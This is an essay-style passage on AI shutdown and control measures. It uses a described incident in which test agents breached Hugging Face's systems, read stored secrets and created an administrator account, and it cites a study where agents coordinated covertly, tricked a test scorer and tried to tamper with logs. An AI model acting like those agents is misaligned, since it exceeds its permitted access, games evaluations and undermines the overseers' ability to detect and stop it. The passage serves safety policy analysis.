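Hugging Face acted sooner. Its security team used AI to sort through warning signs, found the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) acknowledges that the company didn't know which model was behind the attack. It therefore couldn't have told a utility or pipeline company which campus to cut off. Its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, but the companies connected their investigations only when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about credentials OpenAI had found.

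Company employees ended the incident. Hugging Face's staff removed the agents from its systems, and OpenAI's staff stopped the software that ran them. Nothing in either company's account suggests that anyone cut the power or that a government ordered a shutdown, though Hugging Face did report the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI was willing to stop its AI once it understood the problem, so the incident doesn't test what would happen if a company refused. It also doesn't test an AI that was trying to survive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents coordinating for days on an unauthorized message board. According to Greenblatt's summary in the same report, about 1,200 agents used the board, and they worked out how to trick the test's scorer and even tried to tamper with logs. They were trying to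 get a good score on the test and apparently didn't try to copy themselves elsewhere.

### Detection time against switching time

Eight and a half days passed before anyone began to stop the tests, so it would have made little difference whether the final step took a second or an hour. This supports the view that electricity is the wrong thing to control, or at least the wrong thing to improve first. A faster switch helps little if no one knows when to use it or where the dangerous system is running. Barnett and colleagues put tracking down the hardware first in their list of measures for an emergency shutdown, and suggest the AI's internet address as one way to find it.

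How quickly power can be switched off starts to matter if detection improves. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag dangerous behavior. If the staff can't conclusively rule out danger in another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

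Suppose officials had known everything at 04:38 on July 11 and OpenAI had refused to act. If the agents had been running on an off-grid gas campus with no stored fuel, closing the pipeline would have stopped them at around 05:40, more than ten hours before they first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. On a grid-supplied campus, two days of diesel could have kept them running past the download of the source code, 44 hours after 04:38.

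Detection may not improve that much. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports on a test in which Anthropic's monitoring system faced 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so these figures don't show how often ordinary misbehavior goes unnoticed. But a dangerous AI might also design its actions to avoid detection.

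The hours before the shutdown on July 19 are also worrying. Between the alert at 12:03 and the first attempt to stop the tests at 17:37, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They also gained full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. OpenAI's software controls still worked that evening. A more capable or more hostile system might have disabled them in those five and a half hours, and the company would then have needed a way to stop the computers without relying on software.

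### Switches that software can't override

Large circuit breakers generally have a mechanical trip button. The breaker's springs are already wound, so pressing the button opens it even if the control system has failed or been compromised. A hand-operated valve can also stop the gas without the control system. An emergency design could put a few of these devices in a locked enclosure and prevent any software from reversing the shutdown.

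The best place to cut power is usually between the power plant and the data halls. The cooling pumps, lights and security systems could then keep running on separate circuits, and operators could shut the generators down safely. The cut also has to come after the batteries and backup generators, or they will take over. A campus with many separate power blocks would need a switch for each block, or one mechanism that opened all the switches.

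Some data centers already have emergency buttons that cut power to a computer room. The US electrical code contains an optional set of rules for computer rooms, and owners who use it must provide a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment. Many owners dislike the buttons because people have pressed them by accident and shut down the whole room.

Manual controls can also help against attackers. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand in 2015 after hackers took over the software. When Iranian hackers broke into the controls of a Pennsylvania water utility in 2023, its staff switched to manual operation, according to the American Security Project. Spare generators and second pipelines make a site more secure but harder to shut down, while a hand-operated breaker improves security and makes shutdown easier.

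A manual switch takes longer to use than a remote one, because someone has to get to it. That delay is acceptable if detection takes days, but not if detection takes an hour and the nearest authorized person lives three hours away. The obvious remedy is to station someone at the site, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at reactors, and to authorize that person to use the switch.

Gruetzemacher wants shutdown mechanisms to fail safe, meaning that the system disconnects if someone tampers with the mechanism. This would stop an AI from protecting itself by damaging the switch, but it would also let a saboteur shut down the campus that way, which might be easier than attacking hundreds of engines. As a compromise, tampering could set off an alarm and a short countdown, so that people on site could check before the power went off.

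### Who holds the keys

A shutdown switch gives outsiders leverage only if they can use it, but an outsider who can use it alone has a lot of power over a business worth billions of dollars. The usual suggestion is to divide control, for instance by giving one key to the company and another to a regulator. The effect of this depends on how many keys it takes to stop the computers.

Suppose that each key-holder has a 1 percent chance each year of misusing the key, through bribery, deception or bad judgment, and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable or unwilling to act in a real emergency. If these chances are independent, the possible rules compare as follows.

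| Rule for stopping | Wrongful shutdown in a year | Needed shutdown fails | Needed shutdown fails if the company refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either of two key-holders | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Both of two key-holders | 0.01% | 19% | 100% |
| Any two of three key-holders | 0.03% | 3% | 19% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Requiring both keys protects very well against sabotage but lets the company veto its own shutdown. If either key is enough, the company loses its veto, but wrongful shutdowns become far more likely. Requiring any two of three keys, with the third held by a court or an independent safety body, limits both problems fairly well.

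The weak point is the assumption that key-holders fail independently. A forged intelligence report or a persuasive AI system could fool a regulator and a safety body at the same time. Two outside key-holders might also both fail to act if they relied on the company for their information.

Restarting calls for a stricter rule than stopping, because a mistaken restart could release the dangerous system again. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centers could first start up in a "safe mode", in which people check that the threat has gone before normal work resumes. Under a two-key system, it would make sense to require every key-holder to agree before the main breakers are closed.

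### Permits and drills

A state that approves a land lease, or a city that negotiates a development agreement, could require a manual disconnect switch, a list of the people who know how to use it, and a clause in the gas contract that protects the pipeline company if it obeys a lawful shutdown order. An air-pollution agency would have more trouble justifying these conditions because they are unrelated to air quality. Campuses that need few approvals, such as solar sites on private land, could escape the conditions unless a law imposed them directly on the computers.

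Barnett and colleagues rate controls that act on a whole data center as technically ready to use, and most controls built into chips or software as immature. So the main obstacle to a manual disconnect is probably getting agreement on who may use it. Adding a disconnect to a new plant would surely cost very little compared with the plant.

A switch also needs regular testing. At market rents, an hour without power at a 1 GW campus would cost about $1.8 million in lost computing. Shutting down a tenth of the campus for an hour would cost about $180,000, and the company could do it during planned maintenance. A drill like this would show whether batteries or backup generators unexpectedly keep the computers on, how long the staff take, and whether the cooling still works. It would probably also break some hardware, because power supplies and memory often fail when they restart.

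Drills should include the decision to shut down, since that is where OpenAI lost the most time. In June, its on-call staff had already linked the suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. In early July, security leaders didn't grasp the importance of the message board. An exercise with misleading or incomplete evidence would be better practice for this decision than a scheduled breaker test.

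### Sabotage, false alarms and essential services

The strongest objection to an outside shutdown switch is that somebody would eventually misuse it. According to industry surveys cited by the American Security Project, insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders, and every new key-holder is another insider. A rival company or government could also fake evidence of a rogue AI to get a competitor's campus shut down, and an AI system could do the same to remove a more trustworthy AI that was monitoring it. Keeping the switch off all networks and requiring two people on site would make these attacks harder but would not rule them out.

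False alarms are a bigger problem for automatic shutdowns than for manual ones. According to Axios, OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If that means stopping one test, a false alarm wastes a few hours of work. A false alarm that cut the power to a 1 GW campus for a day would cost $44 million at market rents, and after two or three of these the company would be tempted to make the system less sensitive. It seems wiser to automate the small steps, such as pausing a group of agents or cutting its network access, and to leave the main breakers to people.

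A shutdown could also harm people who depend on other services at the site. An owner might run essential services in the same halls as frontier research partly because this would make officials reluctant to cut the power. A permit could require the owner to keep essential services on separate circuits. It would also have to address standby sites, because software that moves a hospital's service to another campus during an outage might move the dangerous AI as well.

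Defenders may need AI during an emergency. When Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The investigators instead ran an openly available model on their own computers and finished the work in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Officials who shut down a whole region's data centers to stop one AI system could also shut down the tools that other people were using to find its copies.
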